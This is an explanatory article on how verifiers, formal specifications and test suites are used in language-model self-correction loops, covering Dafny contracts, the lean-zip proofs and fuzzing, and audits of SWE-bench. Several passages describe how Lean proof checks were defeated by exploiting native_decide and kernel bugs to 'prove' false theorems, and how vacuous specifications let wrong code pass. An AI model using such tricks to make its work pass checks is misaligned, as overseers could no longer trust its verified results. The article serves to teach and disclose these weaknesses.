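# Verifier specifications and interpretable feedback in language-model self-correction

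## Verifiers, specifications and the correction loop

Self-correction means having a language model revise an answer it has already produced. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, define it as refining a model's responses with a language model at the time of use, possibly with help from outside tools or knowledge. In a typical case with outside tools, a programmer asks a model for a function, a separate program checks the function, and the model receives the result and tries again. The separate program is a verifier, which checks the output against a specification and returns a pass or fail verdict, sometimes with feedback about what went wrong. This arrangement suits fields where a machine can check an answer, such as program code, formal proofs and planning problems with explicit constraints.

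### From intent to specification

A user's intent is everything the user wants, and a request in English states only part of it. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], one programmer will keep a single 2 and return [1, 2, 3, 4], while another will remove every number that occurs more than once and return [1, 3, 4]. Both results fit the request. Lahiri calls the difference between what a user means and what a program does the intent gap.

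A specification is a written, checkable statement of what counts as an acceptable output, such as a set of tests, a theorem statement, a list of constraints on a travel plan or a rubric for an essay. In *Specifications*, Stoica, Zaharia and colleagues (2024) distinguish statement specifications, which describe what a task should accomplish, from solution specifications, which describe how to check that an output accomplishes it. A verifier needs the solution specification. In ordinary software, this might be a suite of tests, while the statement specification might be a requirements document. Occasionally one specification serves both purposes, as in "solve x³ − x = 0", where anyone can check an answer by substituting it into the equation.

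Take a function that returns the largest number in a list. Hardly anyone would misunderstand the request, but the checkable version takes some care.

A first attempt at the specification might be "the result is at least 0". *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) uses this clause in an example where a program returns 0 for the list [5, 3, 7] and the specification accepts it. A program that ignores its input and always returns 0 would pass. The clause also rejects correct answers that are negative, such as −3 for [−5, −3].

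"The result is at least every element" is a better specification. It rules out 0 for [5, 3, 7] and allows −3 for [−5, −3], but it also accepts 1,000 for both lists.

Adding the condition "the result is in the list" rules out 1,000 and leaves only 7 for [5, 3, 7]. Debian's *maximum.dfy*, a short example file for Dafny (a programming language with a built-in verifier), contains exactly these two conditions and a proof that they fix a unique answer. If two numbers are both in the list and both at least as large as every element, then each is at least as large as the other, so they are equal.

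The remaining case is the empty list, which contains no numbers, so the two conditions together reject every possible result. Perhaps the user wanted 0, an error message, or some marker for "no value", but quite possibly the user never thought about it. The Dafny file requires the list to be non-empty, so whoever calls the function has to deal with empty lists.

### Preconditions, postconditions and the Hoare triple

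A requirement of that kind is a precondition, which must hold of a program's inputs before it runs. A postcondition must hold of its result afterwards. Together they form a contract. According to Dafny's getting-started guide, the caller must make the precondition true. The function's author may assume the precondition and must ensure the postcondition, which the caller can then rely on.

The standard notation goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, wrote P{Q}R for the claim that if P is true before program Q starts, R will be true when Q finishes. (Textbooks now usually put the braces around the conditions instead: {P} Q {R}.) This is a Hoare triple. For the largest-number function it reads:

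values ≠ [ ]  { Q }  max ∈ values, and v ≤ max for every v in values

A triple does not guarantee that a program finishes. Hoare's example divides x by y through repeated subtraction. The remainder r starts at x, and the program subtracts y from r while y ≤ r, counting the subtractions in q. He proves that at the end x = r + y × q and r is smaller than y. If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 forever, and the triple still holds because there is no final state in which R could be false. Hoare therefore called the property he had proved necessary but not sufficient for correctness. Dafny also proves that programs terminate, except in loops that the programmer has specially marked.

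Hoare's rules of consequence explain why some specifications are easier to meet than others. If a program Q guarantees R, and R implies S, then Q also guarantees S. A program that meets the full contract for the largest number therefore also meets the weaker postcondition "at least every element". The converse does not hold, since the program that returns 1,000 can meet the weaker postcondition without returning the largest number. Preconditions can instead be strengthened, so a function that is correct for all non-empty lists is also correct for lists of exactly three numbers. A postcondition that is weakened far enough is always true, and a specification that contains nothing else is vacuous, meaning that it constrains nothing.

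Hoare distinguished a program's contract from its user's intentions. He held that the most important property of a program is whether it accomplishes those intentions, and he claimed that his method could establish this only if someone can state them rigorously. That condition is hard to meet, even for a function as small as this one.

### Kinds of verifier

Verifiers differ in how they get from a specification to a verdict. A test runner executes the program on chosen inputs and checks that the results match the expected ones, such as 7 for [5, 3, 7]. A type checker reads the program without running it and confirms that each operation receives the kind of value it needs. It could establish that the largest-number function returns an integer, which is true of both the program that returns 0 and the one that returns 1,000.

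A program verifier covers all inputs at once. It translates the code and its contract into logical formulas and passes them to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that checks whether logical constraints can be satisfied together. The solver checks whether any input satisfies the precondition but makes the postcondition fail. If it proves that there is no such input, the contract holds for every input. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, a concrete case in which the program violates its specification. Sometimes the solver reaches neither answer. Dafny works this way, using the Z3 solver.

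A proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq checks a proof step by step against the rules of a logic. The proof comes largely from a person or a language model.

A language model can also act as the verifier, applying a rubric written in ordinary English. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a discriminative verifier, which outputs a probability that the answer is correct, from a generative one, which writes a critique. Such a verifier can judge an essay, which an SMT solver cannot do because an essay has no formal constraints to check. However, the verdict is itself a model's output and may be wrong.

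### The loop

Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, describe correction with three components. A language model M maps an input x to an output ŷ. A critic C takes x and ŷ and returns feedback c. A refine model R takes x, ŷ and c and produces a revised output. In their notation the critic has no specification of its own, only the input x. Writing the specification separately, as s, makes it plain what the verdict depends on:

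1. Generate. The model receives the request x and produces a first attempt, y₀.
2. Check. The verifier takes the current attempt and s, and returns pass or fail.
3. Return feedback. After a fail, the model receives whatever the verifier reports, which may be a single word or a full counterexample.
4. Revise. The model produces a new attempt from the request, the failed attempt and the feedback, and the loop goes back to step 2.
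5. Stop. The loop ends when an attempt passes or the budget runs out.

Suppose the model's first attempt at the largest-number function starts a running maximum at 0 and replaces it whenever it finds a bigger element. The function gives the right answer for [5, 3, 7]. A verifier checking it against the full contract can produce the counterexample [−5, −3], for which the function returns 0, a number that is not in the list. The model changes the starting value to the first element, and the next check passes. If the specification had been only "the result is at least 0", the first attempt would have passed and the loop would have stopped with the bug in place. The loop would also have sent a correct function back for repair, because the correct result for [−5, −3] is negative.

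The amount of feedback in step 3 is a design choice. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compares three levels on the Game of 24, a puzzle in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Rich feedback includes the value of the model's proposed expression. Minimal feedback indicates only that the previous answer was wrong. With no feedback, the experimenters send the original prompt again and the model makes a fresh attempt, which is called resampling. In repair, by contrast, the model edits the failed attempt using the verifier's feedback.

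Even a detailed report can be hard to use. Feedback is localised if it names the part of the output to change, such as the line that sets the starting value. It is interpretable if it uses the same terms as the model's output, so that the model can relate it to an edit. "For [−5, −3] the function returns 0, which is not in the list" is interpretable but not localised, because the model still has to find the line to change. A dump of the solver's internal formulas might contain the same fact in a form that doesn't suggest an edit.

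The loop also needs a rule for stopping when no answer passes. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) describes a version for planning problems in which a model proposes plans and a bank of external critics tests and criticises them. *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024) applies it to travel planning and runs the loop until every critic accepts the plan or 10 iterations have passed. If the loop runs out of iterations, at least one critic still rejects the latest plan. Unless the system labels that plan as rejected, the user can't tell it from one that passed every check.

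### Intrinsic correction and outside verifiers

The critic in this loop can be the same model that produced the answer. Kamoi and colleagues explain that in this setup, called intrinsic self-correction, the model has the same information available when it corrects the answer as when it produced it. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* separates the model's three roles: guessing an answer, giving a yes-or-no verdict on it, and writing the critique. The critique may word things differently, but all of its content comes from the model and the original prompt.

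An outside verifier adds information. For example, running the program shows that the function returns 0 for [−5, −3], whatever the model believed. Pan and colleagues distinguish self-feedback from external feedback, which can come from other trained models, tools or knowledge sources. Kamoi and colleagues treat ground-truth answers as a separate source. Some experiments have used these answers to supply feedback, but a user with a real problem does not have them.

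When a model writes its own tests and then runs them, the verifier is external but the specification comes from the model. Running the tests provides outside information, but the model supplies the expected answers, so if it misread the request, the tests will probably repeat the misreading. How well models correct themselves without outside information is an empirical question that bears on the choice of verifier.

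### Faults in the specification and errors by the verifier

A specification is incomplete if it accepts some output the user would reject, and over-strict if it rejects some output the user would accept. *Spec-Harness* (2026) applies this distinction to single clauses, calling a clause weak if it admits wrong behaviour and wrong if it rejects real behaviour. For a function that returns the largest element of a list, the clause "at least every element" is weak. The clause "at least 0" is both weak and wrong, since it accepts 0 for [5, 3, 7] and rejects −3 for [−5, −3].

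The verifier has not made a mistake in either case. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel example from sorting. The specification requires the output to be in increasing order, and a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The verifier receives only the specification, not the English requirement behind it, so it cannot detect that the items have disappeared.

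A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes an output that violates the specification, and a false rejection when it fails an output that meets it. Dafny can falsely reject correct code. Its guide gives two main causes of failed verification: either the code and the specification disagree, or Dafny is not "clever" enough to find the proof. According to the guide, it can be difficult to tell which is the case. To prove the contract of the largest-number function, Dafny needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass through it. The essential invariant here is that the current maximum is in the list and is at least as large as every element visited so far. Debian's file states this explicitly. Without it, the function would still return the right answer for every non-empty list, but Dafny would report that the postcondition might not hold.

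Language-model judges can reject faithful specifications and accept unfaithful ones. Amster and colleagues gave a model an English requirement and a formal contract and asked whether the two matched. On their Dafny examples, the judge rejected 20% of the faithful contracts and missed a quarter of the mismatches that came from an altered requirement.

When a faulty program passes its tests, whether the specification or the check is at fault depends on what somebody wrote down as the specification. For example, a function meant to return the largest element of a list might instead return the last one and still pass its only test, on [5, 3, 7]. If that test is the whole specification, the function meets it, and the specification is incomplete. If the specification is a full contract and the test is only a quick way of checking it, the pass is a false acceptance. Replacing the test runner with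 a program verifier would catch the bug only in the second case, because the first has no contract to verify the function against.

The word "sound" causes some confusion because writers apply it to both specifications and critics. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject valid behaviour, and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour. In the planning literature, a critic is sound if every plan it passes satisfies the constraints. A sound critic will therefore pass wrong answers that satisfy a badly incomplete specification. Better proof technology does not help with that because, as Lahiri points out, the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

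## What a pass establishes and what it leaves out

Calling a system "verified" leaves open what statement the verifier checked, which parts of the system that statement covers, what the verdict assumes, and whether the statement is the one somebody wanted. The compression library lean-zip is a good first example because a programmer tried hard to break it after AI agents wrote it and proved it correct in Lean in early 2026.

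### The theorem about lean-zip

zlib is a C library for compressing data, and a great many systems contain a copy of it. In *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's chief architect describes how Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had the general-purpose model Claude convert zlib to Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, ran zlib's existing tests on it, and then stated and proved theorems about it. In ordinary notation, the main theorem is:

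if size(data) < 1024³ bytes, then decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok(data)

For any data smaller than about a gigabyte, at any compression level, compressing and then decompressing succeeds and returns the original. The size limit is a precondition, and this result is a postcondition.

The one-gigabyte limit comes from the proof, not from compression itself. De Moura explains that it bounds the proof's "fuel", an allowance of steps, and that Claude chose a number big enough to finish. In a later version of the theorem, shown in slides from Lean, the caller sets a maximum output size and the data only has to fit within it. However, de Moura's *Lean* (2026), the slides for a March 2026 lecture, describes the code as proved "For every possible input," although the theorem still had the one-gigabyte limit at that point. Readers can find this difference only in the theorem itself, though it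 is small because few users will compress a larger file in one piece.

A round-trip property of this kind is also easier to meet than it looks. If compress and decompress both return their input unchanged, decompressing the compressed data always gives back the original, so the theorem holds for a library that does nothing. The theorem alone doesn't establish that the compressed output is smaller than the input, or that any other program could read it.

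Nobody thinks lean-zip is such a library, but the evidence that it compresses comes from zlib's tests, which it passed, and from other theorems about parts of the format. De Moura writes that passing the test suite confirmed that the Lean version behaves like the original, but a finite set of tests cannot confirm that much.

The round-trip theorem also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed. Much of the data a decompression program receives comes from other software, and some of it may be damaged or malicious.

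### What fuzzing found

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (April 2026), kirancodes had a Claude agent test lean-zip with fuzzing software and several tools that detect memory errors. kirancodes first removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code came with proofs, since an agent that expected no bugs might give up early. kirancodes also removed the links to the original C library so that only Lean code remained.

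The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including ZIP extraction, decompression and compression. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on known attacks against zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found four inputs that caused crashes, and kirancodes traced the failures to two bugs.

One was in the archive parser, the code that reads the structure of a ZIP file before anything is decompressed. A ZIP file records the size of each item it contains, and lean-zip requested that much memory without checking the number against the actual size of the file. A 156-byte ZIP file that listed several exabytes of contents therefore made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard unzip tool checks the number first and handles the same file without crashing.

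No proof was wrong here, because the theorems cover compression and decompression, and the file that contains the parser has none. kirancodes compares this with a 2011 study of CompCert, a partly verified C compiler. The study found bugs in the unverified front end but none in the verified optimisation stages.

The second bug was more serious. It was in the Lean runtime, the supporting C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To allocate an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24 bytes, including 24 for bookkeeping. On a 64-bit machine, this sum wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, then n + 24 becomes 23. The runtime reserves only 23 bytes, and the program may then try to read far more data into them, overwriting the memory beyond. This is a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program.

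A malicious ZIP file could trigger the overflow because the unverified parser passed the file's size field to the runtime without checking it. A size check in the parser would have prevented this, but the runtime would still have had the bug. kirancodes reproduced the bug in a five-line Lean program that doesn't use lean-zip, and reported that it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

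The agent found no memory faults in the compiled application code, which kirancodes considers the most remarkable result. This is a good result for Lean but weaker evidence for the value of the theorems. Lean manages memory for the programmer, as Java and Python do, so most programs written in it would avoid these faults without any theorems. The agent gave much of the credit to Lean's type system. The detection tools also look for memory errors and undefined behaviour, so they would not detect a decompressed file with the wrong contents.

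The post's title drew objections on Hacker News. One commenter pointed out that it suggests a flaw in the proof, though the author had found no errors in the proved code. kirancodes replied that the entire binary of a verified system is a fair target, and that a user who loses money to an overflow won't be comforted much to learn that it was in the runtime. The objection is right about the theorem, which is still true and won't need to change when someone fixes the runtime. But people run whole programs, and calling a program verified encourages them to trust all of it, so the title would be a fair reply to that claim.

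### The trusted base

The runtime belongs to lean-zip's trusted base, which is everything a verified result relies on without proof. The base also includes the part of Lean that checked the proofs, the compiler that translated the Lean code into C, the C compiler, the operating system and the processor. A fault in any of these can make the running program behave differently from the one in the theorem.

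Developers can change which software users have to trust. Amazon Web Services uses SampCert, a Lean library that generates random noise to protect people's privacy in data analysis. According to Lean's slides, the deployed version doesn't go through the Lean compiler because SampCert's developers wrote a separate tool to extract the code, so users rely on that tool instead.

The checker matters most because a bug in it can make a false theorem pass. Lean keeps the essential checking in a small program called the kernel. Bugs in the rest of Lean won't make a false theorem pass, provided that the kernel works correctly and the proof doesn't bypass it.

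Some proofs bypass the kernel by using a command called native_decide, which has Lean compile a yes-or-no question into machine code, run it, and accept the answer. This is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds the compiler and the compiled code to the trusted base. In a Lean discussion in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), one participant described native_decide as "well-known to have soundness bugs", meaning bugs that make it possible to prove something false.

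In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which describes a Lean function that extracts part of a string. When asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, the function returns an empty string in Lean's logic, but the compiled version returned the entire original string. A proof could therefore establish by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and by native_decide that it contained text. In standard logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so Trail of Bits used this one to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The editor displayed the blue check marks that indicate success.

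The flaw affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in version 4.34.0-rc1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety part about three hours after the report. They removed the remaining disagreement between the two versions of the function five days after the report.

Trail of Bits stressed that the kernel was not at fault, and a user could have spotted the trick with #print axioms, a Lean command that lists the assumptions behind a theorem. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guide for people who think they have proved something, tells them to accept only three standard assumptions. The list for the false proof had a fourth, with native_decide in its name. The same command exposes another gap in the blue marks. According to Lean's reference manual, they appear even if a theorem depends on an earlier result whose proof is "sorry", the Lean keyword for a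 missing proof.

Listing the assumptions does not help if the kernel is faulty, as it was in July 2026. Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no "sorry". According to skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, it exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested data types. Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of receiving a small reproduction of the bug.

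Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.2 add that the bug could get past comparator, the tool that Lean recommends for checking proofs from people who might be dishonest. Nanoda, a separately written checker, did not have the same bug, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the kernel bug and an unrelated bug in nanoda. Both bugs have since been fixed, so users who rely on a second checker have to keep both checkers up to date.

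These were attacks, and a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger such a bug. A correction loop deserves a little more caution because it keeps producing attempts until one passes. Still, these cases don't suggest that most Lean proofs are wrong. A far more common problem is a valid proof of a theorem that differs from the intended one.

### A valid proof of a different theorem

In November 2025, Harmonic's automated theorem prover, Aristotle, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The problem had been open for about 30 years. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard responded that, before everyone got excited, someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the formal statement was right.

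Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website, replied that the proof was correct but that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. Aristotle had solved the easier one, which is in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors, and as far as Bloom could tell, the proof did not help with it. He thought the easier version was about as hard as a mathematics competition problem and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously.

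The formal statement did match something Erdős wrote, so a careful comparison with the published text would have found no error. But the theorem may still not be the one he wanted, and he died in 1996, so nobody can ask him. Bloom wondered whether Erdős had meant the harder question in 1997 and copied it wrongly, perhaps leaving out a condition that made it hard. Bloom called this pure speculation and gave a reason to doubt it: the 1996 paper does not point out the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it.

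A larger check suggests that mismatches are common, at least for one system. Rivin (2026), in *From 67% to 97%*, gave Aristotle 823 problems from a collection by George Pólya and Gábor Szegő. Lean accepted complete proofs from Aristotle for 97.6% of them (about 803), but Rivin judged only 67.3% of the formal statements (about 554) to be faithful to the original problems.

One problem was to prove that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole number, using both pans of a scale, in exactly one way. Aristotle proved that there is a way but left out the claim that there is only one. This is an incomplete specification, and a reader who skimmed the theorem could easily miss it. Another problem was to count the solutions of an equation. Aristotle proved some helpful intermediate results but never stated the main theorem, so the file passed without containing an answer. Rivin counts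 both cases as proving the wrong theorem. The second should be much easier to catch, since a user only has to check whether the main theorem is there.

These figures come from an informal, single-author report that Rivin posted online. Rivin also uses the report to promote his own system, which he claims is 97.4% accurate. The report links to the evaluations but does not explain how Rivin decided which statements were faithful, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The examples are more persuasive, because anyone can compare them with the original problems.

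In a correction loop, a model that drops half of the problem while translating it into a specification gets a pass and no feedback. Translation mistakes are only one reason written specifications leave things out.

### Tests that reject correct answers

A specification can also be over-strict. OpenAI found many examples when it audited SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks that measure how well models fix real software. Each task gives the model a problem report from an open-source project and the code as it was before the repair. The model has to produce a change that passes hidden tests. The project's developers wrote those tests to check one particular solution, their own repair.

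SWE-bench Verified was meant to be a version of SWE-bench without faulty tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and 500 were kept. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of these 500, chosen because the o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in the tests or the task description for 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

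Of the 82 flawed tasks, 49 had tests that required specific implementation details. One task was to make a diagram tool use type information in Python code. Its hidden tests imported a function called get_annotation, which the task never mentioned, so a model could do everything the user asked, give its function a different name, and fail before any test ran. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three because the original programmer had fixed all three at once. The remaining 7 tasks had other problems.

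In a correction loop, the get_annotation failure would give a model misleading feedback on correct code. An error message that named the missing function would at least let the model rename its own function and pass, whereas a bare "fail" might lead it to rewrite the code unnecessarily.

Some models passed tests like these anyway. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On one, the tests required a setting called edit_only, which the description did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning shows recall of a particular software release that included the setting, so its pass was evidence of what its training data contained as well as of its programming ability.

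OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported the results for the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers, with five reviewing each task, put the number at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

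The percentages in the two audits have different denominators, so they are easy to misread:

| Audit | Tasks in benchmark | Tasks reviewed closely | Judged faulty | Share of those reviewed | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 138 | 82 | 59.4% | 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and researcher | 731 | 286 | 200 | 69.9% | 27.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 731 | 286 | 249 | 87.1% | 34.1% |

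The audit found faults in 59.4% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined, which is 16.4% of the whole benchmark. It did not examine the other 362 tasks. OpenAI chose the tasks for close review differently for Verified and Pro, so the figures in the last column do not show that Pro is the worse benchmark.

The first audit would also have missed most tests that are too lenient, because it looked at tasks that a model often failed, and models tend to pass lenient tests. Its approach was sensible for finding tests that are too strict. The second audit did look for lenient tests, and the engineers named them as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. A test suite can therefore be too strict in one place and too lenient in another, and a benchmark score mixes the two errors.

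OpenAI has some interest in blaming low scores on the tests, because its own models compete on these benchmarks. But its worked examples are public and easy to check, and an independent audit found similar problems. A commenter quoted in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited all of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that 15–24% of its tasks were unsolvable, because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests demanded particular names. That estimate leaves out lenient tests, so it is not far from OpenAI's.

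### A checklist for "verified" results

1. Read the formal statement, including its preconditions. Try to think of a useless program that would satisfy it.
2. Find out which files and functions the statement covers, and treat the rest as ordinary untested code unless there is other evidence for it.
3. Find out what the result relies on. For a Lean proof, list the axioms, look for "sorry" and native_decide, and check the version for known bugs. If the proof comes from someone you don't trust, run a second, up-to-date checker.
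4. Compare the formal statement with the original request one clause at a time, preferably with someone who knows the subject.
5. If the specification is a set of tests, check that the request mentions every name and behaviour they require.
6. If the claim is a percentage, ask what it is a percentage of.

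## Writing a checkable specification, and why it stays incomplete

Before a machine can check an answer, somebody has to decide how much of the request to write down and in what form. Lahiri uses the example of finding the shared elements of two lists. One possible specification is a single test that requires the result [2, 3] for the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. It takes seconds to write and anyone can read it, but it doesn't specify how to handle repeated elements. For [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], a program could return either [2] or [2, 2] and still pass the test.

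### Forms of specification

More demanding specifications rule out more wrong answers, but they usually take more work to write and check.

| Form | What it can express | Main cost | What it often leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and examples | The right output for chosen inputs | Working out each expected output | All other inputs |
| Contracts checked while the program runs | A rule for any input the program receives | Writing the rule as code, and slower running | Conditions nobody thought of, and faults that no run has triggered |
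| Full functional specifications | The correct result for every permitted input | Specialist languages and proofs | Speed, side effects and the surrounding system |
| Theorem statements | Exact claims about mathematical objects | A proof, and a careful translation of every definition | Parts of the original question |
| Rubrics | Qualities with no formal definition, such as clear writing | A judge who applies each item reliably | Items the writer took for granted |

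A contract for the shared-elements function might require every element of the result to appear in both lists. In Python, a programmer can write this as an assertion that runs whenever the function does, so it also covers inputs nobody thought to test. Property-based testing checks such a rule on thousands of generated inputs. *The Specification Spectrum*, a researcher's blog post, gives a sorting example that checks only whether each element is no larger than the next. As with the earlier sorting specification, a function that always returns an empty list would pass, however many inputs the tool generates.

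A program verifier can prove a rule for all inputs, but the rule still has to be the right one. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for shared elements that expert reviewers labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to be in both lists, and it ruled out repeats. An empty result satisfies both conditions, whatever the lists contain. The correction that Lahiri gives is to replace an implication with an equivalence:

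- Original: x ∈ result ⇒ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)
- Corrected: x ∈ result ⇔ (x ∈ a and x ∈ b)

The original specification only limits what the result may contain, while the corrected version also requires every shared element to be there. The corrected version still allows the elements in any order, which the user may not mind. *Position* (2026), a paper on natural and formal languages, uses the term "indifferent underspecification" for details that a user leaves open because any acceptable output will do. Nobody can tell from the specification alone whether a condition is missing for this reason or by mistake.

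*The Specification Spectrum* argues that a full formal specification of a real application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. The post gives no measurements, but the claim is plausible for software with many users and outside services, even though a specification for shared elements needs only a couple of lines. Specifications are easier to write in narrow fields. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system that translates published English descriptions of network formats into a specialised language, from which a tool generates a verified parser. The system has produced parsers for 20 standard formats.

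Theorem statements are exact, but a small error can make one much easier to prove. Amster and colleagues created some of their faulty statements by changing "for every" to "there exists", and a proof assistant will accept a valid proof of either version. Their benchmark also contains 182 Dafny programs that all pass verification even though their contracts don't match the English descriptions. In one example, the description is to remove the first element of an array, but the contract requires removing the last.

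Rubrics can also be specific. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes a system that checks programs against a list of yes-or-no questions. One question is whether a program that deletes old records counts failed reads separately from failed deletes. A language model reads the code and answers the questions, so the result depends on the model's judgement.

### Why something is always missing

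People leave out what they already know. Paltenghi and Chandra, who work at Meta, compared two descriptions of a finished rewrite of that record-deleting program. One was the developer's summary for reviewers, and the other was a longer specification that a model had extracted from the code and from the developer's conversation with a coding assistant. An AI agent that had seen neither the code nor the conversation rebuilt the program from each description. The rebuild from the longer specification met all 12 conditions on the list, while the one from the summary met 3 and didn't compile. The summary explained the main ideas of the rewrite but left out exact rules, such as the separate counting of failed reads. This is a single example, and the comparison is somewhat unfair because the developer wrote the summary for colleagues who could look at the code.

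English instructions can also be ambiguous. In *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked six models to "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b" using Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers from a central one. This could mean copying within the remote computer, from the central computer to the remote one, or from the remote computer to the central one. The researchers intended a copy within the remote computer, but all six models wrote code to copy from the central computer to the remote one, possibly because Ansible's copy command does that by default.

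*Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026), a paper on translating English requirements into logic, points out that the requirements may omit thresholds and time limits, which the translator must then supply. For example, if an alarm must sound "soon" after the pressure drops, someone has to choose a number of seconds before a machine can check the requirement.

Tests cover only the inputs that somebody chose. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 attempt all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An AI auditor then looked for inputs on which each passing patch behaved differently from the project's own repair. The audit overturned about 134 of the 425 passing patches (31.5%), leaving 58.2% of all tasks with a patch that survived. (The paper gives 26.8% of the passing patches, but that is the share of all 500 tasks.) Some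 of the overturned patches may be acceptable, since a user might not care about every detail of the project's own repair.

Requests also assume a particular environment. On Debian, you install the Python package numpy for the whole system with Debian's package manager, under the name python3-numpy. Red Hat's version of Linux uses a different tool and accepts different names. Councilman and colleagues saw models use one method on both systems, which fails on one of them. A user who asks for numpy may not know any of this. Importing numpy in Python isn't a reliable test of the installation either, because the import can succeed just because the current folder contains a file called numpy.py.

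A program can also produce the right result in a way the user would object to. When Councilman and colleagues asked for code to lock a user's password, one model's program directly edited /etc/shadow, the file where Linux keeps hashed passwords. This worked, but a mistake in that file could do serious damage, and the program also changed the rules for when the password must be reset. The earlier version of Meta's record-deleting program would meet the requirement "no old records remain", but it wasted a limited allowance of database writes by trying to delete every type of record, whether or not it existed.

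Contracts often can't express what a repair changes. Ma and colleagues tried to build formal specifications for 266 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, and 22 failed with every verifier because the repair changed nothing that a precondition or postcondition could describe. Most of these repairs only renamed or moved code, and others changed internal data structures or side effects.

### Why only the user can approve a specification

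Tests, comments and existing code can help check a specification, but each is another written account of what the user wanted and may leave out the same things. Lahiri treats the user as the only authority because the intent exists only in the user's head.

Councilman and colleagues make the same argument with sets. Let U be the set of programs the user would accept and S the set of programs that satisfy the specification. A verifier can test whether a program belongs to S, but nobody can write a procedure that tests whether it belongs to U, since only the user knows what is in U. A user who can't read the program may not be able to test it either.

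Lahiri's preferred approach is to ask the user a few well-chosen questions. TiCoder, a system he helped to develop, works in four steps:

1. A model generates several candidate programs and tests from the request.
2. TiCoder picks out tests on which the candidate programs give different results.
3. The user answers "yes", "no" or "undefined" to each proposed result.
4. TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answers.

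If the task is to find the elements that two lists share, TiCoder might propose [2, 2] as the result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3]. If the user says no, it discards the programs that keep repeats. The user may never have thought about repeats, in which case the question helps them decide what they want as well as record it. *OSFoundry* (2026) describes a similar process for operating systems, in which an agent studies the existing code and then asks the developer about whatever is still unclear.

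In a study, 15 professional developers correctly judged 84% of AI-written code with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and reported a lower mental load. The results are encouraging, but the study was small and used benchmark problems, and Lahiri co-authored most of the research he surveys. The 84% measures how well the developers judged code, not how complete the resulting specifications were. TiCoder also can't raise a question about a misreading that all of its candidate programs share. Sometimes there is no user to ask, as with Erdős problem 124.

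### Finding ambiguity with repeated translations

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, look for disagreement between specifications instead of programs. They tested their system, VERIMED, on 64 safety requirements for a haemodialysis machine, which cleans a patient's blood. One requirement is that the temperature of the dialysis fluid "must be within 33 to 40°C".

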